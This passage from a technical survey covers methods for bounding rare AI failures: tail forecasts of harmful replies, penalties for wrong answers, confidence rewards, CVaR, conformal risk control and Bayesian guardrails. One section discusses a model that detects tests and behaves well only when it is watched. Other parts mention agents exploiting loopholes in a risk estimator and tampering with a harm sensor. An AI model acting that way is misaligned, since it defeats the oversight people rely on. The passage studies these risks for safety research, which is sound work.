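The forecast is sensitive to the few queries that determine it. If the second probability were one in 30,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about one in 310.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that asked several Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these tests, they measured a query's risk as the probability that the model would reply with one specific harmful sentence, which they could compute without generating any replies. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. Of these forecasts, 72 percent were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86 percent of those from 900 queries to 90,000.

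The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72 percent cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Even 34 percent is too often for an upper limit with 95 percent confidence, which may be too low only 5 percent of the time.

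By comparison, the rule of three requires no assumption about the shape of the tail. If none of 900 test queries has a probability of harm above one half, a developer can state with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one query in 300 exceeds that level. That bound still allows about 300 dangerous queries among 90,000. The fitted tail gives a much more precise estimate, but only if the pattern in the ten riskiest test queries continues at larger scales. Suppose one query in 50,000 mentions an unusual kind of dam that the model gives dangerous advice about. A test of 1,000 queries would include no such query 98 percent of the time, and the fitted line would then not account for them.

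The test queries must also come from the same distribution as the queries in deployment. Jones and colleagues assume this, but note that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model. They checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking this by simulating deployments of that size would cost too much.

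Angell and colleagues combined their estimates with a similar forecast. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30 percent to predict the worst risk in the rest, with good results. However, the random split probably put rewordings of the same request in both parts, which would make the prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

### A model that behaves differently in tests

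All these calculations assume that a model responds to an input the same way in testing and in use. Wu and Hilton discuss a model that looks for signs that it is being tested and behaves well only when it finds them. Three million clean trials would then limit the probability of failure in tests but not in use. Importance sampling over replies does not solve this, because the altered model receives the same test queries, on which the original model's probability of harm may in fact be tiny.

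One proposal is to test the model on a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability to anything it could encounter in use, and then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output over that whole distribution. The definition of catastrophe would have to be so strict that no model could satisfy it by accident.

The required probabilities could be extremely small. Suppose one in a billion inputs from the broad distribution are ones the model would classify as real use, and the developer wants the probability of catastrophe on those inputs to be below one in a million. The overall probability must then be below one in a million billion, and plain testing would take three million billion trials without a failure. The activation methods might not need so many trials, since they do not have to find an input that triggers the failure, but Wu and Hilton tested theirs only down to one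 in a billion, on models with at most four layers.

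## Abstention, tail-weighted losses and conformal risk control

Showing that a finished model fails less than once in a million cases takes more test cases than most developers can collect, so researchers have also tried to change how models are trained and used. A developer can reward a model for declining to answer when it is unsure, give the worst cases more weight in training, or use a fresh sample of cases to decide how cautious the system should be. These methods work well for errors that occur often enough to measure, but for very rare failures they need data that developers usually don't have or assumptions they usually can't justify.

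### Penalties for wrong answers

Most benchmarks encourage guessing because a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for errors and telling the model the size of the penalty. The tester chooses a confidence target t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's best answer is correct with probability p, the expected score for giving it is

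p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive, making answering better than abstaining, only when p is greater than the target t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. In the earlier example of emptying a reservoir quickly, a model gave "yes" a probability of 60 percent. With a target of 0.75, "yes" has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

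Kalai and colleagues trace the idea of penalizing errors to a paper from 1970. They add the step of stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high.

A dangerous decision needs a much higher target. If the council tolerates one wrong answer in a million, t is 0.999999 and the penalty is 999,999 points. Suppose a model is right 99.99 percent of the time on one kind of question but treats its answers as certain. Its expected score if it answers is −99 per question, so it should abstain. But it has a 90 percent chance of getting full marks on a test of 1,000 such questions. The scoring rule leads to the right choice only if the model can distinguish a 99.99 percent chance of being right from a 99.9999 percent chance, and training and testing provide little evidence about that difference.

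The rule also scores abstention as zero, which is right only if abstaining does no harm. If the river is rising and the software abstains, leaving the gate alone may cause a flood. The council then has to compare the risk of moving the gate with the risk of leaving it alone, and a high confidence target does not determine which is smaller.

### Four models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues tested this kind of scoring in February 2026 on the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA, using a simple method of reducing hallucinations. A model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

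Each cell below gives the average score without this check, followed by the score with it.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

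The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised its penalised score. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject a method that removes many errors. Scoring with the penalty is enough to reverse that decision, whether or not the model is told about it. Stating the penalty also raised the scores of all four models, even without the check.

They also tried instructing the model to always give its best guess, with no penalty for errors. The check then raised accuracy by one or two points, but this gives little evidence about abstention, because the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

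With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A score below zero means that a model's accuracy on the questions it answered was below the target. With the penalty of 9, which favours answering only above 90 percent confidence, each model was right on fewer than 90 percent of the questions it answered. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, and these models would do better on easier questions. Still, there is little reason to trust a model with a target of 99.9999 percent if it misses a target of 90 percent on hard questions.

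The earlier comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini shows how a cautious model can appear to know less than it does. Under ordinary scoring, o4-mini scored 20.6 percent and GPT-5-mini 16.0 percent. When both models were instructed to always guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, at 21.8 percent compared with 20.2 percent for o4-mini.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so in ordinary use a model would have to estimate the stakes itself. Another weakness of the consistency check is that it catches only errors that vary between attempts. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95 percent of the time, two attempts will agree on it about 90 percent of the time.

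### Training on stated confidence

Developers can also build the penalty into training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to state a confidence q with each answer. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, minus the Brier score, so a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

If an answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward works out as

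p² − (q − p)²

The best confidence to state is therefore p. The reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct, so the reward encourages both accuracy and calibration.

A reward for calibration alone would not do this, because a model could get the maximum reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about using calibration error to measure hallucination, since a model that is always wrong and always states zero confidence has no calibration error.

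Replacing the Brier score with log loss brings this problem back, even with the point for correctness. The expected reward for stating the right confidence becomes p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for p between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns zero, so a model whose best answer had an even chance of being right would do better to answer wrongly on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule avoids this if the reward for correctness is large enough.

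A bounded scoring rule penalizes overconfidence only slightly when failures are rare. Suppose an answer is right 99.9 percent of the time and the model assigns it a probability of 1. Under the Brier score, this overconfidence lowers the expected reward by 0.001², or one millionth of a point. Under log loss, the expected penalty would be infinite. A developer could compromise by using log loss but treating all probabilities below one in a million as one in a million. The reward for a correct answer would then have to exceed about 13.8 points to keep the incentive for accuracy. The model would still receive the larger penalty only when the rare error occurred during training.

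Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets. The calibration errors below are in percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
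|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| The same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward itself. When the researchers instead asked the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error fell only from 37 to 34 points. In a separate run on mathematics, the new reward reduced the error from 26 to 10 points.

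On unfamiliar questions, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was still 21 points. Damani and colleagues describe such errors as often high in absolute terms, and they found that the model could give high confidence to several contradictory answers. A question about a rare hazard is likely to be unfamiliar, and a safety case would most need accurate stated confidence on such questions. In a version of the mathematics model first trained on written examples of uncertainty analysis, the gap on unfamiliar questions was 18 points, but accuracy on them fell from 50.9 to 43.8 percent. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

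### Giving the worst cases more weight

A tail-weighted loss counts the worst cases more heavily than an ordinary average does. The best-known measure of this kind comes from finance. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 99 percent level is the average loss over the worst 1 percent of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that for a loss L and a level α it equals

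the minimum over c of: c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / (1 − α)

E is the expected value. At the minimum, c is the value at risk, the level of loss that separates the worst cases from the rest. With this formula, a program can adjust c and the model's parameters together without knowing in advance which cases will be the worst.

Suppose two models forecast the river over 1,000 days, ten of which have severe storms.

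| | Loss on each ordinary day | Loss on each storm day | Average loss | CVaR at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 5 | 0.149 | 5 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.208 | 1 |

Maximum likelihood prefers model A because its average loss is lower. CVaR prefers model B, and so would a town that worries about floods.

Distributionally robust training leads to much the same objective. The developer specifies a set of distributions close to the training data and minimises the average loss under the worst of them. If the set consists of every reweighting of the data that increases any case's weight at most 100-fold, the worst one puts all the weight on the 1 percent of cases with the highest loss, and the objective is exactly CVaR at 99 percent.

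Weighting rare events more heavily can correct the imbalance in log loss between common and rare events. If a dam fails with a probability of one in a million and training counts each failure 1,000 times, understating the risk a thousandfold adds about 0.0059 nats to the expected loss instead of 0.0000059. The weighted model's forecasts will be about 1,000 times too high, but the developer can undo this by dividing the odds by 1,000.

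Giving more weight to the tail works only if the data contain failures. If a million daily records include no dam failure, multiplying the weight of failures by 1,000 or by a billion changes nothing. In the weather experiments by Sun and colleagues, no reweighting of the reduced training data could have restored the missing tropical storms, although extra weight on the strongest remaining ones might have helped. If the records include one failure, heavy weights make the model fit the details of that dam on that day. CVaR at the 99.9999 percent level, computed on a million records, is the loss on the single worst record.

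Weights may also have little effect on a model flexible enough to fit every training case. In the linear setting that Soudry and colleagues analysed, multiplying a case's weight by 100 has the same effect as reducing its margin by ln 100, or about 4.6. This fixed difference matters less as training continues and the margins grow without limit, so the decision boundary ends up where it would have been without the weights.

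Some robust methods move examples as well as reweighting them, for instance by turning a 150 mm storm into a 200 mm one, so they can cover events outside the record. But the developer has to decide how far to move the examples and what outcome to assign to the new ones. If the training data show no failures at 150 mm and the developer gives the altered storm the same label, the model learns to predict that the dam is safe at 200 mm.

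### Reporting a bound instead of a best estimate

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and report a cautious estimate instead of the model's best one. Allikivi, Järve and Kull (2024), in *Cautious Calibration in Binary Classification*, motivate this with the example of a self-driving car that sets its speed based on the estimated probability that the road is clear. If the road is clear, the car gains an amount equal to its speed. If there is an obstacle, it loses an amount equal to its speed raised to a fixed power.

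Suppose the power is 2 and the road is clear with probability 98 percent. In the example's arbitrary units, the best speed is 24.5, with an expected gain of 12.0. If the estimate is one point too low, at 97 percent, the car chooses a speed of 16.2 and the expected gain is 10.6. If it is one point too high, at 99 percent, the car chooses 49.5 and the expected loss is 0.5. Ordinary calibration methods are designed to be right on average, so their estimates are too high about as often as they are too low.

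Allikivi and colleagues instead compute a lower bound on the probability of a good outcome. Their method assumes that the model ranks cases correctly, so that a higher score never means a lower true probability. To find the bound for one case, they take the 2,000 calibration cases with scores at or just below that case's score, count how many turned out well, and apply a standard confidence bound for proportions. Because the calibration cases have true probabilities no higher than that of the case being assessed, the count is, if anything, too low, which makes the bound conservative. The same bound could be too high for the lowest-scoring cases in the group, so it should not be applied to all of them.

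The test used simulated data because the true probabilities for real data are unknown. It covered 100 relationships between score and probability, all with probabilities between 0.9 and 1, and drew 500 calibration sets of 10,000 cases from each. At the 99 percent confidence level, the simplest version of the method gave a bound that was too high for 0.19 percent of randomly chosen cases. Three standard calibration methods gave estimates that were too high 50 to 55 percent of the time. The method's guarantee applies to each case separately, not to a whole set of estimates from the same data. With the most conservative version, more than 99 percent of the sets of bounds contained no errors, but in the worst sets up to 17 percent of the bounds were too high.

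For very safe systems, sample size limits the bound the method can give, as in the rule of three. If all 2,000 cases in a group turn out well, the bound is only about 99.8 percent. A bound of 99.9999 percent at the same confidence level would require about 4.6 million cases with similar scores, all turning out well.

The result also depends on the ranking. Suppose a model can't detect cracks and gives a cracked dam the same high score as a sound one. The bound then holds on average for dams with that score, but the risk for the cracked dam could be far higher.

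### The conformal threshold rule

Conformal methods use a set of new, labelled cases to determine how cautiously to act on any model's output. The original form, conformal prediction, produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended this guarantee from missed answers to other kinds of loss.

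Suppose the gate software gives each adjustment a risk score and refers the riskiest ones to an engineer. Its setting λ controls how cautious it is, and a higher λ means more referrals. The loss on a case is 1 if the software makes an adjustment that causes a flood, and 0 otherwise. More generally, losses can take any value from 0 to 1, as long as raising λ never increases them. The developer chooses a limit α, collects n calibration cases, and uses the lowest λ at which

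(total loss on the n cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. This holds for any model, however badly calibrated, and any distribution of cases.

The extra 1 in the formula stands for the loss on the next case, which is unknown but can't exceed 1. If the developer could see all n + 1 cases, they could choose the lowest setting with an average loss of at most α. The actual rule counts the unknown loss as 1, so it always chooses a setting at least as cautious as this hypothetical one. If the cases come in random order, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the next one, so its expected loss at the hypothetical setting is the average, which is at most α. Its expected loss at the actual setting is no higher.

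With 999 cases and a limit of 1 percent, the rule allows at most nine failures, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 1 percent. A stricter limit requires more cases.

| Limit on expected loss | Cases needed if none fails | Cases needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 199 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 1,999 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | 1,999,999 |

With fewer cases than this, no setting satisfies the formula, even if every case goes well. The rule then uses the most cautious setting, which must be safe in every case for the guarantee to hold. For the gate software, this would mean referring every adjustment to an engineer, which would preserve the guarantee but make the software useless.

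The requirement of 999,999 cases is lower than the three million from the rule of three because the guarantee is weaker. It limits only the expected loss averaged over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Suppose the software can either make every adjustment or refer every adjustment, and its adjustments cause floods at a rate of two in a million. About 13.5 percent of runs of 999,999 cases will contain no flood, and the rule will then let the software act at twice the permitted risk. In the other 86.5 percent, the rule makes it refer everything, so the average risk is about 0.27 in a million, well within the limit. But a council that runs the calibration once and sees no flood cannot tell whether its software exceeds the limit.

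Collecting the cases is also a problem when the loss is catastrophic. The real gate would supply a million cases in less than a year, but any failure among them would be an actual flood. The council would have to use a simulator instead, and the guarantee would apply only to simulated floods.

### Conformal methods for language models

This framework works well for language models when the failures are ordinary errors. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that samples several replies to each question, has the model rate how similar they are, and abstains when they agree too little. Conformal calibration sets the required level of agreement. On several factual question sets, the method kept the hallucination rate below the chosen limit. On a dataset with long answers, it abstained much less often than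 a method based on the model's own token probabilities. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two methods did about equally well.

With 999 labelled questions and a limit of 10 percent, the threshold rule allows 99 wrong answers. If the loss counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, a system could decline 80 percent of them, get half of the rest wrong, and still meet the limit. The developer therefore also needs to report how often the system answers and how accurate it is when it does.

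*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) combines conformal calibration with tail-weighted measures. It addresses harms such as toxic replies, for which human ratings are expensive and automatic ratings may differ from human judgement. The method uses a sample of human ratings to decide how strictly to apply the automatic score. It provides a high-confidence limit on CVaR and on other weighted averages of the quantiles of harm. Such a limit is stricter than one on the expected loss alone, and it suits a developer who cares more about the worst replies than the typical one.

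Even CVaR at the 99 percent level, which averages harm over the worst 1 percent of replies, can largely miss a one-in-a-million catastrophe. Catastrophic replies would make up one ten-thousandth of that 1 percent. If harm runs from 0 to 1 and each of these replies has a harm of 1, they add at most 0.0001 to the CVaR. A developer who set a limit of 0.2 for toxicity would hardly notice the increase. Raising the level to 99.9999 percent would make the measure sensitive to the catastrophe, but then only about one reply in a million would provide any information about it.

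### When the average hides the dangerous case

Conformal guarantees need no assumption about the model, but they require the calibration cases and the next case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally probable. Independent draws from a fixed distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability fails if the calibration cases come from three dry years and the next case from a wet one, or if the calibration cases are ordinary users' questions and the next question comes from an attacker looking for weaknesses.

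A system that chooses its own actions can also break the assumption. For example, the planner that chose among 20 untested actions in effect selected for the model's errors, so its chosen actions are likely to be more dangerous than a random calibration sample would suggest. Extensions of conformal methods can correct for a known change in distribution by reweighting the calibration cases, but as in training, reweighting can't make up for situations missing from the sample.

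Even with exchangeable cases, conformal risk control only limits the average risk across situations, so the risk in a rare situation can be far above the limit. If the river is high on one day in 100, software that causes a flood on half of those days and never on others causes floods on 0.5 percent of all days, which satisfies a limit of 1 percent.

The council could calibrate the software separately for days when the river is high. A limit of one in 1,000 on those days would require at least 999 high-river days, or about 100,000 days of records. A limit of one in a million would require about 100 million days of records. The council would also have to know that the height of the river matters. If the danger comes from a crack that nobody has noticed, the council would have no reason, from the calibration cases, to treat cracked dams as a separate group.

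## Bayesian bounds on the probability of harm

Bengio wants to limit the risk of each action separately, whereas conformal methods limit only the average risk. At a dam, for example, a program would check before every gate adjustment whether the probability of a flood is too high under any credible theory, such as that the dam is cracked.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024; Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) proves two theorems that could support such a check, which it calls a guardrail. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (Bengio) contrasts such case-by-case checks with current safety tests, which it describes as spot checks.

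The guardrail follows a framework that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The framework combines a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks actions against the specification. In the Bayesian version, the world model is a probability distribution over theories, and the verifier compares an upper bound on the probability of harm with a threshold. Bengio and colleagues say it remains an open question whether and how anyone can carry out this programme.

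### The cautious but plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote goes wrong if that member is in the minority. Following the most pessimistic member would be safe, but some theories fit the evidence much better than others. The guardrail therefore also uses each theory's posterior probability.

The first theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. For a proposed action, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory. The theory with the largest product is the cautious but plausible one, and its probability of harm serves as the limit. Suppose there are three theories about opening a dam's gate:

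| Theory | Posterior | Probability of a flood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dam is sound | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| The gate is worn | 0.09 | 2% | 0.0018 |
| The core has a weak layer | 0.01 | 10% | 0.0010 |

The worn-gate theory has the largest product, so the limit is 2 percent. The posterior predictive, the sum of the products, is only 0.37 percent. The limit is high enough if the dam is sound or the gate is worn, but if the core has a weak layer, the probability of harm is five times the limit.

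Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the limit is at least as high as the probability of harm under that theory. If the guardrail picks another theory, that theory has a lower posterior but a larger product of posterior and harm probability, so it must give harm a higher probability than the true theory does. As independent data accumulate, the true theory's posterior approaches 1, so it eventually becomes the highest and stays there. The theorem does not establish how many observations this takes, and nobody can tell that it has happened without knowing which theory is true.

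When an event is rare, the posterior can take a very long time to favor the true theory over a rival. The logarithm of the ratio between the true theory's posterior and the rival's rises, on average, by the KL divergence between their predictions at each observation. If a dam fails on one day in a million and the rival theory puts the rate at one in a billion, the divergence is about 0.0000059 nats a day. At that average rate, a rival that starts out 1,000 times more probable would remain more probable for about 1.2 million days of records.

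The theorem also assumes that no two theories give the same probabilities to everything observable. The sound-core and weak-layer theories violate this assumption for the reservoir that nobody has emptied quickly, because they give the same probability to every record. Suppose the sound-core theory has a posterior of 0.999 and puts the risk of quick emptying at 0.1 percent, while the weak-layer theory has a posterior of 0.001 and puts it at 10 percent. The product of posterior and risk is larger for the sound-core theory, so the bound is 0.1 percent. A longer record won't change the posteriors, so the bound will stay at 0.1 percent even if the weak-layer theory is true.

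### A bound for changing data

The second theorem holds even when theories agree about everything observed so far and the data aren't independent. It suits an agent better because an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

The theorem relies on the fact that observations rarely provide strong evidence against the true theory. Let W be 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. Each observation multiplies W by a ratio: the weighted average of the probabilities that all the theories gave to that observation, divided by the probability that the true theory gave to it. Taking the expected value of this ratio weights each possible observation by its true probability, which cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of the averaged probabilities. That sum is at most 1, so W never rises in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale.

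For example, suppose water seeps through a dam on 20 percent of days under the true theory and 10 percent under a rival theory, and each theory has a posterior of one half. W is then 2. A day with seepage lowers W to 1.5, and a day without seepage raises it to 2.125. The expected value of W after the next day is therefore still 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 2.125 = 2.

Ville's inequality (1939) says that if a quantity is never negative and never rises in expectation, the chance that the quantity ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose price never rises in expectation. If the price had more than a 5 percent chance of ever rising twentyfold, an investor could buy the share, wait to sell at that price, and profit on average, which is impossible. Applying the inequality to the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior shows that, with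 a probability of at least 95 percent, the posterior never falls below a twentieth of its prior. More generally, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times its prior.

The guardrail can therefore ignore theories whose posteriors are low enough. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

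true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set

This holds for every action and at every time, so δ limits the chance that the bound ever fails. In the earlier table, an α of 0.005 keeps all three theories and gives a bound of 10 percent, while an α of 0.02 drops the weak-layer theory and lowers the bound to 2 percent.

The required value of α depends on the true theory's prior, which nobody knows in practice. With δ at 0.05:

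| Prior probability of the true theory | α must be below |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.025 |
| 1/1,024 | about 0.00005 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | about 4 in 10³² |

The last row would apply to a theory that takes 100 bits to describe, under a prior that halves a theory's weight for each additional bit. A 100-bit description is very short for a theory of the world.

Unlike the limits from testing, this bound needs no minimum number of observations. To lower the chance of failure from 5 percent to one in a million, a council could divide α by 50,000. But a smaller α keeps more theories in the set, so the council would have to be more cautious.

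Bengio and colleagues show that the limit on how far the posterior can fall cannot be improved in general. Suppose the true theory assigns the first observation a probability of 5 percent, a rival theory assigns it 100 percent, and both assign the same probabilities to everything afterwards. If that observation occurs, the true theory's posterior falls to about a twentieth of its prior (when the prior is small) and stays there.

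The set can also protect against tampering with the records of harm. Suppose a sensor records floods, and one theory defines harm as an actual flood while another defines it as a flood the sensor records. While the sensor works, both theories fit the data equally well, so no amount of data favours the right one. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay in the set. If the first theory also counts disabling the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to disable it.

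### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, a standard kind of problem called a bandit. Each arm has ten features, each present or absent, and the agent can see them. A hidden list determines which features are worth a point. The reward for pulling an arm is its total points plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by giving each of the 1,024 possible lists the same probability.

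The machine explodes and ends the episode if a single payment exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the average payment expected from the best of ten arms, so pulling the best arm typically causes an explosion very roughly half the time. An agent seeking high payments therefore tends to choose the most dangerous arms. Bengio and colleagues intended this setup to represent a user whose goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

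The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 pulls each for every setting. A guardrail blocked an arm if its estimate of the chance of an explosion exceeded a threshold C. If it blocked every arm, the episode ended.

| Guardrail's estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| True probability (the guardrail knows the hidden list) | Almost no explosions when C was small enough, many when C was 0.1 |
| Posterior predictive | No explosions when C was small, frequent ones when C was larger, generally with lower rewards than the guardrail that knew the list |
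| First theorem | Few explosions and low rewards |
| Second theorem, α near 0 | Few explosions and low rewards, even when C was larger |
| Second theorem, α near 1 | Few blocked arms and frequent explosions |

A threshold of 0.1 was unsafe even with perfect knowledge, because 25 pulls that each carry a 10 percent risk lead to an explosion 93 percent of the time. With intermediate values of α, the second theorem's guardrail performed much like the posterior predictive. It sometimes had more explosions and lower rewards, and sometimes the reverse.

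The more elaborate guardrail had no clear advantage over a plain average of the theories. But this experiment was as favourable to the average as possible, because the computer drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, which made the posterior predictive the correct probability given the evidence. Caution should help more when the prior is wrong, but the experiment did not test that case.

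In a second test, the agent pulled arms at random, and explosions did not end the episode. The test measured how often the limit was at least as high as the true risk. The theorem guarantees this with a probability of at least 1 − 1,024α, so it guarantees nothing once α exceeds one in 1,024. For larger values of α, the limit was high enough much more often than the theorem required, but most of these successes were for the safer arms. For arms with a true risk of 50 percent, a large α usually produced a limit that was too low. A developer who looked only at the overall success rate would miss these failures on the most dangerous arms.

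### If no theory is right

Both theorems assume that the true theory is on the list and has some prior probability. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise with an example much like this one. A Bayesian considers only two theories of a coin, that it lands heads 60 percent of the time and that it lands heads 40 percent of the time. The coin is in fact fair. Every head favours the first theory, and every tail favours the second by the same amount. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1 for one of the false theories. If the tosses continue forever, the Bayesian will switch infinitely often between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

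Bayesian methods can also produce confident errors. The usual remedy is a very broad prior, such as one that includes every computer program. Bengio argues that such a prior would contain a correct explanation, or at least the best one that people could put together from existing theories. But a broader prior is likely to give the true theory less weight, which requires a smaller α.

Sceptics also doubt that a Bayesian system would handle unfamiliar situations better than a large collection of ordinary networks. If its prior favours the same patterns as ordinary training does, its posterior will contain the same misleading patterns. Defenders reply that a Bayesian method might represent the plausible theories with far less computing power than such a collection, and might be easier to prove theorems about. Both advantages would depend on algorithms that researchers have yet to develop.

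### Approximating the posterior

Nobody can compute the exact posterior over all computer programs or any comparably rich set of theories. Calculating how well a single theory fits the data is often easy, but turning that into a posterior probability requires summing over all the theories.

Bengio proposes amortised inference, in which developers train a neural network to estimate the posterior probabilities. Training takes a lot of computation, but the network then handles each new question quickly. During training, the network generates theories and a program checks them against the data to show whether the network assigned them too much or too little probability. The data and the prior determine the correct answer, so developers can improve the approximation with more computing power alone. Bengio contrasts this with most scenarios of AI catastrophe, in which the danger grows as systems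 become more powerful.

This argument fits the second theorem better than the first, which needs enough data for the true theory to become the most probable. Both theorems also require searching, for each proposed action, for the theory that makes it look most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the second theorem's set of theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

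Bengio distinguishes three kinds of error in an approximate posterior. If the network gives the right theories slightly wrong probabilities, developers can measure the errors and widen the safety margin. If it gives a bad theory too much probability, the guardrail may block some harmless actions, but the true theory is still in the set. Checking the network's proposals against the data also tends to expose bad theories. The dangerous error is giving a good theory almost no probability, so that the network hardly ever proposes it for checking.

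Suppose the exact posterior probability of the weak-layer theory is one half, but the network estimates it at one in a billion. With an α of 0.00005, the theory drops out of the set. If only the sound-core theory is left and it gives no risk of collapse, the guardrail reports a limit of zero. A single network fitted by maximum likelihood might make the same confident error, although Bengio expects the guardrail to make it less often.

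A prior based on description length would help with Bengio's plan to include published theories, because the system could describe one by citing it instead of spelling it out. He also suggests that the system keep sampling theories while in use, so that it spends more time on difficult decisions. He compares this to AlphaGo, which searched through possible continuations of a Go game before choosing a move.

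Bengio and colleagues also ask what would stop the agent from finding loopholes in the network that estimates the risk. Like the planner with 20 untested actions, the agent could choose the actions whose risk the network has underestimated.

### Whether the guardrail would forbid everything

A guardrail that follows the most pessimistic credible theory might never allow an action. For almost any action, someone can write a theory that fits all the data and also predicts that this action will cause a disaster. The extra prediction makes the theory a little longer than the best one, so it has a lower posterior, but it stays in the credible set unless α excludes it.

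Suppose the true theory takes 100 bits to describe and already has most of the posterior. If α is 4 in 10³², the set includes any theory that fits the data equally well and is up to about 100 bits longer. That is about 12 characters of ordinary computer text, enough for an exception such as "day 9: flood", so the guardrail might have to block every adjustment on day 9. Data collected before day 9 would not rule out the exception, and by then there could be another one for day 10. A longer true theory would require a smaller α, and the set would then include even longer exceptions.

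One reply is that safety decisions rarely depend on a complete theory. Any single description of every stone in a dam is very improbable, but the descriptions under which opening the gate by a centimetre is harmless may together have nearly all the probability. The guardrail could therefore assign each partial hypothesis, such as "opening the gate by a centimetre will cause a collapse", the combined probability of all the complete theories that imply it.

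Suppose there are a million equally probable theories, and ten of them predict that an action will cause a collapse. A guardrail that considers complete theories must include those ten, because each is as probable as any other, so it will block the action. The partial hypothesis of a collapse has a probability of one in 100,000, combined across the ten theories, so a guardrail that ignores partial hypotheses below one in 10,000 would allow the action.

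This makes action possible but weakens the guarantee. The second theorem covers the case in which one of the ten theories is true, whereas the new rule accepts a one in 100,000 chance that one of them is. The rule is therefore close to using the posterior predictive, and its safety depends on whether the prior gives those theories the right combined weight. Bengio and colleagues list bounds based on partial explanations as an open problem. They compare such explanations to the cautious stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong.

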